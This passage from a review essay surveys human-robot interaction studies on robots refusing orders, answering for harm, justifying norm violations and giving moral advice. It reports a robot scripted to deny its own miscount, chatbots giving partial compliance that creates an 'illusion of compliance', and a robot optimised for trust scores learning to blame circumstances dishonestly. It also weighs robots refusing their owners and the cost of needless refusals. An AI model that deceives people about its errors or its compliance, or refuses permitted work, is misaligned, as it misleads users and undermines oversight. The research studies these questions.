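People liked full answers best, even when their imagined motive was malicious. Among the refusals, they rated partial compliance highest and direct refusal lowest, with partial compliance lowering the positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explained refusals slightly ahead, especially on transparency. Motive by itself had almost no effect on the ratings, but whether the reply matched people's expectations had a large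 effect.

The researchers also found that the nine language models they tested seldom used partial compliance. The reward models that developers use to score replies during training often ranked it last among the refusals. Zheng and colleagues see this as a gap between what models learn to do and what users want, and recommend partial compliance as a way to keep people safe and satisfied.

That advice would be risky for a robot. Zheng and colleagues themselves say partial compliance creates "an illusion of compliance". The 2021 review warns against robots that appear to accept an improper request and then never carry it out, because this misleads people about the robot and they may lose trust in it when they find out. If asked to look in the wallet, Pepper could say that students usually carry a little cash. The reply would sound helpful and protect the other student's privacy, but it would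 also suggest that Pepper saw nothing wrong with the request.

The ratings cannot show whether the illusion is worth it, because participants gave them right after a single exchange, before they could discover they would never get a proper answer. Participants were also role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they kept to their assigned motives. Only the people making the request gave ratings, although the wallet's owner would have more reason to want a clear no.

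The chatbot study and the Pepper experiment both found that blunt replies reduce people's goodwill toward a machine. A refusal with an explanation loses less goodwill than a blunt one and, unlike partial compliance, gives the person a reason they can respond to. In the NAO demonstration, the person could offer to catch the robot because it had explained its refusal.

### Learning to refuse in a simulation

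The experiments so far tell designers how people react to a refusal that someone else has scripted. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, try to train robots to choose among refusals for themselves. Their Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a benchmark from December 2025, is a simulation in which a robot receives a series of orders, some of them risky, from a simulated person. The robot has an imperfect estimate of the risk and information about the person's mood and trust. It can respond in seven ways:

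- comply
- refuse without giving a reason
- refuse with a neutral explanation
- refuse with an explanation that expresses concern
- refuse with an explanation and offer something safer
- ask for clarification
- propose an alternative without refusing first

The robot learns by trial and error which responses earn the most reward. The reward puts most weight on safety, then on progress with the task, and least on social factors such as keeping trust at a suitable level. The simulated person's trust changes after each step by a formula that amounts to this:

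new trust = (1 − leak) × old trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for an accident + bonus for an explanation

The leak makes old trust fade a little at each step. To set the bonuses and penalties, Kuzmenko and Shvai had 54 people read ten short stories about risky orders. The participants were 22 years old on average and mostly based in Ukraine. In one story, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each story ended with one of three responses. Participants' trust in the robot averaged 2.84 out of 7 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered something safer, such as fetching a dolly.

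In the simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky orders, compared with 25.8% for one that refused whenever its risk estimate passed a fixed threshold. The trained robots did much better, as the table shows. Each cell gives the percentage of risky orders that led to harm, the number of refusals per episode, and average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Familiar kinds of people | Unfamiliar people and added disturbances |
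|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7%, 14.2, 0.94 | 9.9%, 27.9, 0.46 |
| Memory of earlier steps added | 1.9%, 16.6, 0.97 | 11.4%, 25.5, 0.56 |
| Compliance blocked at high risk | 1.3%, 15.6, 0.99 | 8.3%, 31.2, 0.58 |
| Limit on accidents added | 1.5%, 16.9, 0.97 | 8.9%, 30.1, 0.46 |

Blocking the robot from complying when the risk was high was the safest method in both settings. According to the paper's abstract, this "eliminates unsafe compliance", but some harm remained, presumably because the block depends on the robot's estimate of the risk, which can be wrong. In unfamiliar conditions, every method led to more refusals, more harm and much less trust.

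Kuzmenko and Shvai also removed the robot's options to ask clarifying questions and offer alternatives. Harm with familiar people then rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the score for refusing at the right times, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

We can learn little about real users from these results. Every story in the study involved a clearly risky order, so nobody rated a robot that refused a harmless one. Needless refusals are half of the problem that the benchmark is supposed to measure, but the study has no data on how much they reduce trust. In the formula, an explained refusal gets its bonus whether or not there was any danger, and the simulated person never tires of explanations. In one set of runs, a trained robot refused about 19 times per episode and kept an average trust of 0.98, which seems unlikely with a real person in a warehouse.

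Participants also rated only three of the seven responses. The four they never saw were a neutral explanation, a refusal without a reason, a clarifying question, and an alternative offered without a refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge the omission of the last two. Asking questions helped partly because the designers made each question halve the error in the robot's estimate of the risk. A real person might give a confusing answer, or take the question as a sign that the robot was about to agree.

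The benchmark is still useful for comparing training methods under identical assumptions. But the finding that explanations help to sustain trust mostly reflects an assumption built into the benchmark. Kuzmenko and Shvai plan to follow up with videos, robots controlled by hidden operators, and small trials with real robots, which could show whether the formula for trust resembles how people behave.

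### Should a robot obey its owner?

Many people dislike the very idea of a robot that says no. New America's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* reported that a British tabloid called the Tufts demonstrations "terrifying" when they became news. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* observed that the NAO at the edge had reversed two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot must obey people unless that would harm a human, and may protect itself only when this does not conflict with obedience, whereas the NAO put its own safety first.

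People alarmed by robots that refuse orders have a reasonable objection. Owners are usually responsible for what their robots do and often know things that the robots do not. A robot that can refuse will sometimes refuse wrongly, perhaps in an emergency. Its norms may also come from the manufacturer, which would then have a say in what happens in the owner's home. The can-tower experiments strengthen this worry, because a third to a half of participants gave way to a robot that sobbed and pleaded over a stack of cans. A company could presumably use the same tactic to discourage customers from cancelling a subscription.

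IEEE Spectrum argues that a robot could not realistically obey everyone it meets. That is true, but an owner could agree and still expect the robot to obey them. In an interview with Gordon Briggs, Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* raised a closer comparison with soldiers, who train to follow orders but must still use their judgement when an order seems illegal. Briggs accepted the comparison. It shows that one role can include both obedience and refusal, although a soldier can be held responsible for a bad decision in a way that a robot cannot.

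Briggs and colleagues make a different argument in their review, that saying no is how people working together usually discover a misunderstanding. They illustrate it with Asimov's story "Runaround", in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium without telling it that their lives may depend on the errand. Speedy finds dangerous vapours near the deposit and circles it, caught between the order and the need to protect itself.

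The review describes two ways the story could have gone if Speedy had been able to object. In the first, Speedy reports that the vapours might damage it, an engineer explains that they may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes ahead. In the second, Speedy objects before setting out because its charts show volcanic activity, and the engineer names other places to look. In both versions, the engineers get what they want sooner because Speedy objects first.

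Nobody has measured how often a robot's refusal exposes a misunderstanding. The review's examples are invented, and the people in the can-tower experiments had not misunderstood anything. But the argument still holds if refusals only sometimes expose a misunderstanding, because an objection takes a few seconds, while carrying out a mistaken order can wreck the robot or injure someone.

The argument supports objecting more than it supports refusing. Speedy obeys once it knows what is at stake, and the NAO walks once it hears that someone will catch it. A robot that always voiced its objection and then obeyed its owner would expose the same misunderstandings and leave the final decision to the owner. This seems the right arrangement for orders that put only the owner's property at risk, including the robot itself.

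The case for outright refusal depends on other people's rights. An owner has no right to a neighbour's fence or another student's wallet, so the owner's authority over the robot doesn't make it acceptable for the robot to take either. The robot should refuse such orders even when the owner insists. It may still be wrong about the facts, such as whose wallet it is, and giving its reason lets the owner correct it. But a robot that believed every correction would be easy to manipulate. It could reasonably trust its owner's promise to catch it if it falls, but it should hear from the student who left the room before looking in the wallet.

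## When people call a robot to account

A robot that refuses an order gives its reasons before it has done anything. People may also object to something a robot has already done, and then it has to answer for its conduct. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had a robot wrongly deny each participant a cash prize and then stand by its verdict.

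### The robot that never made mistakes

Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels from the Japanese research institute ATR. It seemed autonomous, but a hidden researcher controlled its speech and movements. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) gives the script. Robovie offered to shake hands, showed the student a bonsai tree, complimented their shoes and joked that it would wear the same ones if it had feet. Each student also saw an experimenter contradict Robovie about where the tree came from. Robovie stuck to its answer, and the experimenter then remembered that the robot was right and apologised.

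The experimenter then left the student and Robovie to play a game. The student had two minutes to spot objects from a list of 20 and would win $20 for finding at least seven. Robovie kept score. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven, but Robovie announced that the student had found only five.

If the student objected, Robovie gave one of several prepared replies. It said that it never made mistakes like that, that the student had seemed nervous, or that it was the one responsible for the decision. If the student complained that this was unfair, it answered, "How is this unfair?" If the student held up the list with the objects crossed off, it insisted that it accurately recalled only five. If the student asked which five, it said that it had kept track only of the number. A second experimenter stepped in once the argument was settled or going in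 circles, or when the student shouted or fell silent.

In the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), Heather Gary, one of the researchers, said of the students, "Most argued with Robovie." Some accused it of lying or cheating. The coding manual separates accusations, which claim that Robovie was misleading the student on purpose, from ordinary objections. "I got eleven" and "You're one stubborn robot!" are objections, while "I think you rigged the test" is an accusation.

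Someone who calls a robot a liar might only be venting, so the researchers also interviewed each student for about 50 minutes. Sixty-five per cent held Robovie at least somewhat accountable. The students held it less accountable than they would a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change.

Their reasons varied. One thought Robovie's technology was more to blame for the miscount. Another said it would be easy to say that Robovie was just a robot, and so compared forgiving it to forgiving a dog that has tracked mud over the furniture.

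The result shows that many people will blame a robot that talks to them, but the set-up may have affected how many did. When students argued, Robovie repeatedly told them that it was responsible, so some of them may have believed it. About a third of the students had seen its arm fail to rise for the handshake, which may have made a malfunction seem more likely. The interviewer revealed the hidden operator only after asking about accountability, and any student who already suspected one may have been blaming a person. The comparison is also uneven, because the students had argued with Robovie but only imagined the person and the vending machine, and the vending machine's offence was different.

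Kahn and colleagues argued from the students' judgments that the law of armed conflict should take account of the moral accountability of robots that hurt people. The judgments are weak support for this, because they show only that people assign some blame to a robot over $20. They do not settle whether a robot deserves any blame, or how much belongs to whoever sent it into battle.

### What could Robovie have said?

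People negotiate moral criticism through justifications, excuses and apologies, as Malle notes in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* Robovie could not have justified its verdict, because its miscount upheld no norm. It could have offered an excuse, such as having misheard some answers, or apologised and handed over the $20.

Robovie instead denied everything, which is probably the most unpleasant response for the other person. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Some participants met a robot that had failed through incompetence, and others met one that had failed through a lack of integrity. Denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation in both cases. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared the same three responses with explanation and silence, and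 recommended compensation.

*I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes an earlier study in which a human accountant was accused of deliberately filing a false tax return. People trusted the accountant more after a denial than after an apology. The paper itself tested apologies and denials with a robot that broke its promise not to use a power-up against its human opponent in a game. According to *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (2025), which summarises this line of research, an apology can help if people put the robot's failure down to a lack of competence. However, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found that people may want to punish robots that admit wrongdoing.

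Most of this research concerns robots that fail or behave selfishly. But a robot that has to weigh one norm against another will sometimes harm somebody's interests while working as its designers intended. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), compared the two kinds of harm. Participants went on a simulated military mission with a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

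Kox and colleagues measured three aspects of trustworthiness: ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (caring about the other person's welfare), and integrity (keeping to principles that the other person accepts). Ratings of all three recovered when the partner said it had made an error, but only ratings of ability recovered when it said it had made a choice. The results were the same for the human partner and the robot.

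This makes sense, because a partner that missed a threat still wanted what the participant wanted. A partner that knew about the risk and went ahead has different priorities, and its account confirms this. A robot in that position needs to defend its priorities.

### One act, three replies

Suppose a resident of a care home tells a robot that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets. The robot promises not to tell anyone, but then tells the nurse. When the resident confronts it, the robot could reply in three ways.

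| Reply | What the robot says | What the resident learns |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "Yes, I told the nurse." | The robot admits what it did |
| Explanation | "I told her so that she would check your blood pressure." | What it was trying to achieve |
| Justification | "I told her because protecting you from serious harm matters more than keeping a secret." | Which norm it put first, and which one it broke |

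A robot like the one in the shop, which compares what it did with the best alternative, could work out the third reply from its ranking of the two norms.

The explanation conveys part of the justification by implicature, since most people who heard it would guess that the robot was concerned about the resident's health. But it does not show that the robot gave the promise any weight. A robot with no concept of a secret could have given the same explanation, so the resident would be right to worry about what else it might pass on.

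The title of a paper by Malle and Phillips states its finding: "A robot's justifications, but not explanations, mitigate people's moral criticism and preserve their trust". A later paper, "The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement", is about robots that have to violate one norm to uphold another. In its three experiments, with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when the robot had done the opposite of what the participant thought was right.

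Malle and Phillips's title denies that explanations help, while the later paper makes the slightly weaker claim that justifications help more than explanations. The later claim is easier to believe, because people can often guess the value behind a stated goal.

The difference may be small. Each experiment had about 1,200 people, and splitting that many into two equal groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Most of the disapproval could also remain after being reduced, and a care home deciding what its robots should say would need to know how much did.

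Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) consider explanations and justifications in dialogue about tasks, where a robot has to say why it cannot or is not permitted to follow an instruction. In such cases, the person can still change the instruction. When a robot has already told a nurse a resident's secret, however, the resident can only decide how to treat the robot from then on.

### Blaming the act and trusting the robot

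The result for people who disagree with the robot is surprising because they have already rejected the reason it gives. The resident may believe that she should decide what she swallows, and hearing that her safety matters more is unlikely to change her mind. *The Power of Justifications* concludes that people blame the robot for the particular act but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

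People often treat each other this way. Someone who loses a court case may think the ruling was wrong and still be content to have the same judge next time, because the judge took both sides' arguments seriously. Blame concerns what the robot did, while trust is partly a prediction of what it will do next. From the justification, the resident learns that the robot understood it was breaking a promise and how it ranks promises against health. Both help her predict what it will do, even if she disagrees with the ranking.

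It is less clear what she would do with them. She might rely on the robot more to fetch help if she fell, but never tell it another secret. A questionnaire that averaged these two attitudes into one trust score could show an increase even though she had lost the kind of trust she cared about most.

Kox and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each aspect of trustworthiness separately, and their result looks less encouraging for justifications. Their robot told people about its priorities, but ratings of its benevolence and integrity did not recover. At least two differences could reconcile this with the justification experiments. First, "I put the mission first" gives a goal without saying why the mission was worth the risk, so it is closer to an explanation than a justification. Second, the robot had endangered the participants themselves in the military simulation, while *The Power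 of Justifications* describes its participants as observers, and it is harder to accept that something else mattered more when you were the one put at risk.

If the second account is right, the robot's justification might satisfy the nurse or the resident's daughter but not the resident. Researchers could test this by giving the same justification to the person the robot has wronged and to a bystander, then asking both to rate the robot's benevolence and integrity as well as their overall trust in it.

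Participants may also have responded to moral language in general. A robot that talks about harm and promises sounds more sophisticated than one that talks about blood pressure, and people might trust it more for that reason, whatever it says. A study could test this by having the robot cite a norm unrelated to what it did. For example, the robot could say it told the nurse because everyone deserves equal treatment. If trust rose just as much, the particular norm would hardly matter.

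Whether an act needs defending may also depend on who performs it. Kox and colleagues describe research in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone diverts it towards a smaller number. People blamed humans for diverting it and robots for not diverting it. They apparently expected a robot to save as many lives as possible. If people expect the same of a robot in a care home, a robot that kept the secret might have to defend its choice more than a nurse who did.

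### Reasons that do not suit a robot

A reason that sounds fine coming from a person can sound absurd coming from a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) tested this with the offer of a cookie. They showed American adults a picture of a man or a NAO robot holding a box of cookies, and analysed answers from 292 participants. The man or robot claimed to have just been eating with friends and to have some cookies left over. Half of the participants were also offered $2 to eat the cookie.

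Offering to pay someone to eat a cookie is odd enough to make people wonder what is wrong with it. Lebrun and colleagues call these imagined risks and hidden motives phantom costs. Participants said whether they would eat the cookie, then rated the intentions behind the offer, the plausibility of the story about friends, and how well words such as "sincere", "ethical" and "reliable" applied.

Participants rated the story's plausibility on a seven-point scale, giving it an average of 5.45 when the person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. Those who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, were more willing to eat the cookie and gave higher trust ratings. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that a robot's explanation has to suit the robot and also adequately account for what it is doing.

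The advice is sensible, but the evidence that an implausible reason *causes* distrust is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary plausibility separately, and people who were already wary of the robot may have been less inclined to believe its reason. If implausible reasons greatly reduced trust in a robot, people should have trusted this robot less than the person. The two scored about equally on moral trust, and the robot scored higher on competence and reliability. Perhaps people's high expectations of machines made up for the implausible reason.

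The paper also reports that people suspected the robot of fewer bad intentions than the person, and that plausibility affected those suspicions more for the robot. The signs of the paper's regression coefficients do not fit both statements, so the overall link between plausibility and trust is safer to rely on.

In the care home, a human carer could say, "I told the nurse because I lost my own mother that way," but it would be ridiculous for a robot to say this. "Because I care about you" is a harder case, since people disagree about whether a robot could mean it. Kox and colleagues point out that a robot's priorities ultimately come from its developers, which suggests a plainer reply, such as "I am designed to report serious risks to health, even if someone asks me not to."

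That reply is believable, and it shows the resident that her complaint is with the people who chose the rule. But on its own it sounds like an official citing policy, so the robot would still have to explain that the rule is meant to protect residents from serious harm.

A believable reason can also be false. Robovie's untrue claim that it never made mistakes is much more believable from a machine than a story about eating with friends.

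### Trust that a robot has not earned

If justifications raise trust even among people who think the robot acted wrongly, a manufacturer could make its robots more trusted by improving their justifications without changing their conduct. Research on repairing trust suggests that the most effective answer is often not the most honest. *Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot failed at a navigation task. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and blaming a lack of integrity repaired it worst. A robot trained to maximise its trust ratings would presumably learn to blame circumstances whether or not they were at fault.

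The justification experiments cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved, because they measured how trustworthy the robot seemed. A robot that ranked safety above secrecy when it decided and one that made up the ranking afterwards could give the same justification and get the same rating. Arnold and colleagues want a robot's answers to reflect how it decides, so only the first robot would satisfy them. A listener usually cannot tell the two apart.

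Even a sincere justification is evidence only about the robot's values. Suppose the resident had stopped taking her tablets on her doctor's advice. The robot would then have broken its promise needlessly, and its justification would sound just as good. Before trusting it with another decision, the resident would want to know whether it had checked why she stopped.

People seem to take repeated misconduct into account. Esterwood and Robert, whose work the same 2025 paper describes, tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that violated trust several times. None of these responses fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity or restored trust to its starting level. This is mildly reassuring, but the robot may have violated trust again before it had time to recover, and the study did not test justifications.

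A more direct test would give participants two care robots that both say safety comes before secrecy. Over a series of decisions, one would reveal secrets only when safety required it, while the other would also reveal harmless ones. If participants came to trust the second robot less, they would be checking its justification against its behaviour. If they trusted both equally, they would be letting the justification excuse bad conduct.

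Justifications at least make such checks possible. A robot that says it breaks promises only to prevent serious harm should report a resident who hides a bad fall, but not one who hides chocolate. An apology commits the robot to much less. Checking also requires a record of what the robot did and what it knew at the time. The students with Robovie could list the objects they had found, but the robot claimed to have kept only a count, so they had nothing to compare their list with.

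## Robots that give moral advice or rebuke people

Besides citing norms to justify its own actions, a robot can tell people what they should do, by advising them before they act or rebuking them afterwards. In most experiments on advice, a robot speaks to people before they get a chance to lie for a little money, and researchers check whether fewer of them lie.

### Rule, identity and role

In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Kim, Wen and colleagues gave a NAO robot three sentences to say against cheating, each based on an ethical theory.

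| Advice | Theory behind it | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Deontology, which judges actions by moral rules | "Cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior." |
| Identity | Virtue ethics, which is about a person's character | "Cheating to maximize your bonus will make you a cheater." |
| Role | Confucian role ethics, which derives duties from a person's roles and relationships | "A good MTurk community member would not cheat" for a bonus "at the expense of other MTurkers." |

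MTurk is Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the participants had signed up for the study.

Earlier research had found that when one person advises another, "Don't be a cheater" prevents more cheating than "Don't cheat". People can easily overlook one dishonest act of their own, but less easily while thinking of themselves as cheaters. Kim and colleagues therefore expected the identity sentence to work and the rule sentence to fail. They also expected the role sentence to work, since it too draws attention to what sort of person the listener is.

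Identity differs from role in that, according to some versions of virtue ethics, someone could become honest or brave alone on an island, whereas role ethics is about being a good parent, student or colleague to particular people. In this experiment, the role sentence was also the only one of the three to mention that cheating would cost somebody else money. If it had worked better than the others, the reason might have been that mention rather than the role.

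Role ethics also changes how a robot might refuse a request. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, Wen, Kim and colleagues imagine someone asking a robot for help with cheating. A norm-based answer is "I cannot help you cheat because cheating is wrong." A role-based answer gives a different reason, "because I am your classmate and a good classmate should not do that." The listener then has to work out what a good classmate does and why, and Wen and colleagues suggest that thinking this through could have more lasting benefits. The role-based answer also requires the robot to have a role that people recognise, and a robot that called itself a classmate might sound odd.

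*Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (Wen, Han and Williams, 2022) describes the first software that centres a robot's moral reasoning on its relationships with people. When someone breaks a norm, the robot's response can depend on its relationship with that person.

### Advice before a game of dice

Kim and colleagues tested the three sentences on 199 people, who watched the NAO on video. The robot introduced itself as a research assistant and explained a game. Participants went to a separate website, threw a virtual die as often as they liked and reported their first throw. A one earned 10 cents, a two 30, a three 50, a four 70, a five 90 and a six nothing.

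The researchers could not see the throws, so they could not tell who had lied. But if everyone had been honest, each number should have made up about a sixth of the reports. About 33 of the 199 people should have reported a six, but only 12 did.

The number of fives gives a rough idea of how many people lied. Suppose that liars always claim a five and everyone else reports truthfully. If *L* is the share of liars, then

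share claiming a five = *L* + (1 − *L*) / 6

because a sixth of the honest people really did throw a five. Solving for *L* gives the last column of this table.

| Advice from the robot | Claimed a five | Estimated liars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 51 (35%) | 22% |
| Rule | 20 of 53 (38%) | 25% |
| Identity | 23 of 48 (48%) | 38% |
| Role | 20 of 47 (43%) | 31% |

All four groups claimed significantly more fives than chance would produce. The three groups that heard advice claimed slightly more fives than the group that heard none, but none of these differences was significant.

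Kim and colleagues see preliminary evidence for rule-based advice, because people who heard it claimed fewer fives than those who heard the other two kinds. But people who heard no advice claimed even fewer, so on these figures giving no advice worked better than giving any of the three kinds.

However, even the group without advice heard some moral talk, because before the game the robot told everyone that they shared a limited pool of money with the next participant and that cheating would leave that person with less. The advice may therefore have had little further effect, especially the role sentence, which makes nearly the same point.

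Later in 2021, the same team ran the game again with 663 people and recorded each person's real first throw, so they could tell who had lied. Some participants watched the robot, and others watched a human research assistant say the same things. Role-based advice from the human reduced the odds of cheating by 62% compared with no advice. If 30% of people cheated without advice, about 14% would cheat with it. None of the robot's advice had a significant effect.

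These results are weak evidence that people accept moral advice from a person but not from a robot. The p-value for the human's advice was .0465, just under the usual limit, and the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.95 times the odds without advice. The team also made six comparisons, three for each speaker, so even if no advice ever worked, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result. They reported no direct test of whether the human's advice worked better than the robot's.

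A 2024 journal paper by Kim, Wen and colleagues provides much better evidence that the robot's advice fails. In three studies with 1,693 participants in total, they again found that none of the three kinds of advice deterred cheating. Introducing the robot as a machine with moral capacities made no difference.

Kim and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the more moral capacity people saw in the robot, the more likely they were to cheat. They attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be limiting your freedom. A robot that seems to judge people may provoke defiance, whereas they can easily ignore a warning from a machine that merely plays recordings. But this is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. If participants rated the robot after the game, those who had just cheated may have felt that it disapproved of them, and so rated it as more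 moral.

In the first study of Petisca's doctoral thesis, a robot that only looked at people inhibited cheating, while one that made small talk did not. A robot might therefore encourage honesty more by keeping quiet, perhaps because small talk makes it feel like company rather than someone watching.

### Students who gave away lottery tickets

One experiment seems to contradict all this. Kim, Wen and colleagues, in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (2023), asked students at George Mason University to copy handwritten invoices into a computer for about 15 minutes. Each student earned nine tickets in a lottery for a $50 gift card. They then sat facing a Pepper robot, which described a fund for students at the university with financial or health problems.

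Pepper then gave one of two short speeches. Both began with the statement that the decision was "entirely up to you". In the rule-based speech, Pepper said that everyone is obliged to follow moral principles, and that the principle here is to help people in need. In the role-based speech, Pepper reminded students that they belonged to the university's community, where a friend or a friend's friend might need help, and said that a responsible friend would donate. Afterwards, Pepper lowered its head and shut down so that the student could decide in private.

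The researchers analysed the donations of 61 students. Those who heard the role-based speech gave a median of seven tickets, compared with four among those who heard the rule-based speech. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who heard the role-based speech would have given more about 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

The p-value was .048 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers had predicted this direction. But a two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would have given about .10, so the result could be due to chance.

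Even if the difference in donations between the two speeches is real, it does not show that Pepper persuaded anyone. Every student heard a speech, so nobody knows how many tickets they would have given if Pepper had only described the fund. The role-based speech may have raised donations, or the rule-based one may have lowered them. There is some evidence that the rule-based speech lowered them, because students who heard it tended to give fewer tickets the closer they felt to other students, with a strong correlation of −0.61. Kim and colleagues suspect that the speech put these students off, and that they then claimed to feel close to others to make up for giving little, though they call this speculation. A simpler possibility is that students who already cared about their classmates disliked hearing a robot lecture them about their obligations.

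The dice experiments found that advice did not help compared with silence. The donation experiment compared two kinds of advice and found that role-based advice worked better than rule-based advice. Both findings could be true. However, the first dice experiment conflicts with the donation experiment on which kind is better, since role-based advice did slightly worse there, though the difference was not significant.

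One of several plausible reasons for that difference is the relationship involved. "Other MTurkers" are strangers whom the listener will never meet, while the students in need might include a flatmate. An appeal to a role works only if people care about the role, and they have little reason to care about being a good member of an online marketplace for small tasks. Kim and colleagues also point out that stressing group membership could backfire when people divide money between their own group and outsiders, because it might encourage favouritism.

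Another is that NAO warned people against doing wrong, while Pepper invited them to do good and told them they were free to refuse. If reactance explains why the warnings failed, an invitation should provoke less of it. Donating also meant giving up less, since a ticket had only a small chance of winning anything, whereas a lie in the dice game brought guaranteed money.

Pepper was also in the room and spoke for much longer, which might have made it more persuasive overall. But both groups of students met the same robot, so its presence alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. The two speeches also differed in that only the role-based one asked students to imagine a friend in trouble, and charities have long known that people give more readily to someone they can picture.

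Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the donation experiment with a third group who hear only the description of the fund and a fourth who hear the role-based speech from a person. The original researchers list the lack of a human adviser as a gap.

### Time to think about the advice

In the dice game, people faced the temptation immediately after hearing one sentence. Wen and colleagues have studied whether advice works better if people stop to think about it first.

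A shorter version of their paper on norms and roles, *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (2021), reports four experiments with 316 people. Participants counted how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared in pages from an 1847 book of trades, a dull task that is easy to do carelessly. Between two rounds of counting, a NAO robot on video either just thanked them or also gave a reminder. In the rule-based reminder, the robot said that, in return for payment, "you are obligated to provide high quality data." In the role-based one, it said that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data."

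In three of the experiments, the reminders made no clear difference to accuracy. In the fourth, people who heard the role-based reminder improved most, with a Bayes factor of 17.6 for the comparison with no reminder. After hearing the robot and before counting again, these people had filled in a questionnaire about doing paid work well. Wen and colleagues suggested that the questionnaire had made them reflect on their role. But participants in the first experiment had also filled it in at that point, without any such benefit. There were only 55 of them, and they had already answered the same questions once.

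In *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, Wen, Kim and colleagues then deliberately tested the effect of reflection with 119 new participants. Everyone heard one of the two reminders. Half then had to write what they thought of the robot's words, and afterwards how convincing they had found them and why. They had to spend at least three minutes on each answer and type at least 300 characters.

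The people who wrote reflections made an average of 3.6 fewer errors in the second round than in the first, compared with 0.2 fewer for the others. The Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was 34.8, which is very strong evidence. For an effect of the kind of reminder, it was 0.19, which means the data were about five times as probable if the kind of reminder made no difference. Role-based reminders led people to write more about roles, but those people counted no better.

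The time people spend thinking about a reminder seems to matter more than the ethical theory behind it. It is less clear that they need the robot's reminder, because the experiment had no group who reflected without hearing one. Six minutes of writing about why careful work matters might by itself improve people's counting. Participants may also have inferred from the exercise that the researchers were reading their answers closely. Testing whether the reminder helped would require a group who wrote about careful work after the robot had only thanked them.

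People in these experiments gained only a little time by miscounting. In the dice game, a person who has thrown a two and could claim a five already knows the honest answer, and may use six minutes of reflection to find an excuse for lying. The game would be a good way to test this.

In Confucian ethics, as Wen and colleagues describe it, people develop morally by repeatedly observing others, reflecting and practising over a lifetime. This gives some reason to expect that one conversation will not be enough. A single reminder between two counting tasks tests very little of this process.

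### Who gets the blame for advice

Suppose a robot advises an emergency dispatcher to send the only ambulance to a bus crash instead of to one critically ill patient, and the patient dies. One might expect people to blame the dispatcher and not the robot, because the robot only gave advice.

Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Advice* that people blamed advisers in a moral dilemma about as much as they would have blamed them for making the decision themselves. In the first experiment, 555 people judged a human or a robot who had given advice. The finding held up in a second experiment with 1,326 people, which varied whether the adviser and the decision-maker were human or robotic.

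A hospital or ambulance service might try to protect its robot from blame by having it advise staff and leaving the decisions to them. These results suggest that the public would blame the robot anyway. That blame could be fair, since a dispatcher with ten seconds to decide will often do what the robot advises.

The second experiment also found that people blame those who ignore moral advice, and that they blame a robot that ignores a human the most. The case of a human ignoring a robot matters more in practice at present, because the prospect of blame puts pressure on staff. A dispatcher who disagrees with the robot has to consider how the decision will look afterwards, as well as whether it is right. That pressure does some good if the robot usually gives good advice, but the dispatcher may know something the robot does not, such as that the caller always exaggerates.

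People judge robots harshly for ignoring them, and this may extend to robots that refuse orders, although an order differs from advice. A robot that overrides a human on moral grounds may be blamed more than a person would be for doing the same, even when the robot is right, which gives it another reason to explain its refusal.

People in these studies blame someone else for ignoring a robot's moral advice, which also seems inconsistent with behaviour in the dice game, where people ignored such advice when 90 cents was at stake.

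### Answering an insult

In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (2015), Jung, Martelaro and Hinds studied what happens when a robot objects to an insult in a team. They gave a problem-solving task to 57 teams, each made up of two participants and an actor whom the participants took for another team member. During the task, the actor made a hostile remark, either about the work or as a personal attack. In about half of the teams, the robot objected to the remark and tried to repair the damage, and in the rest it let the remark pass.

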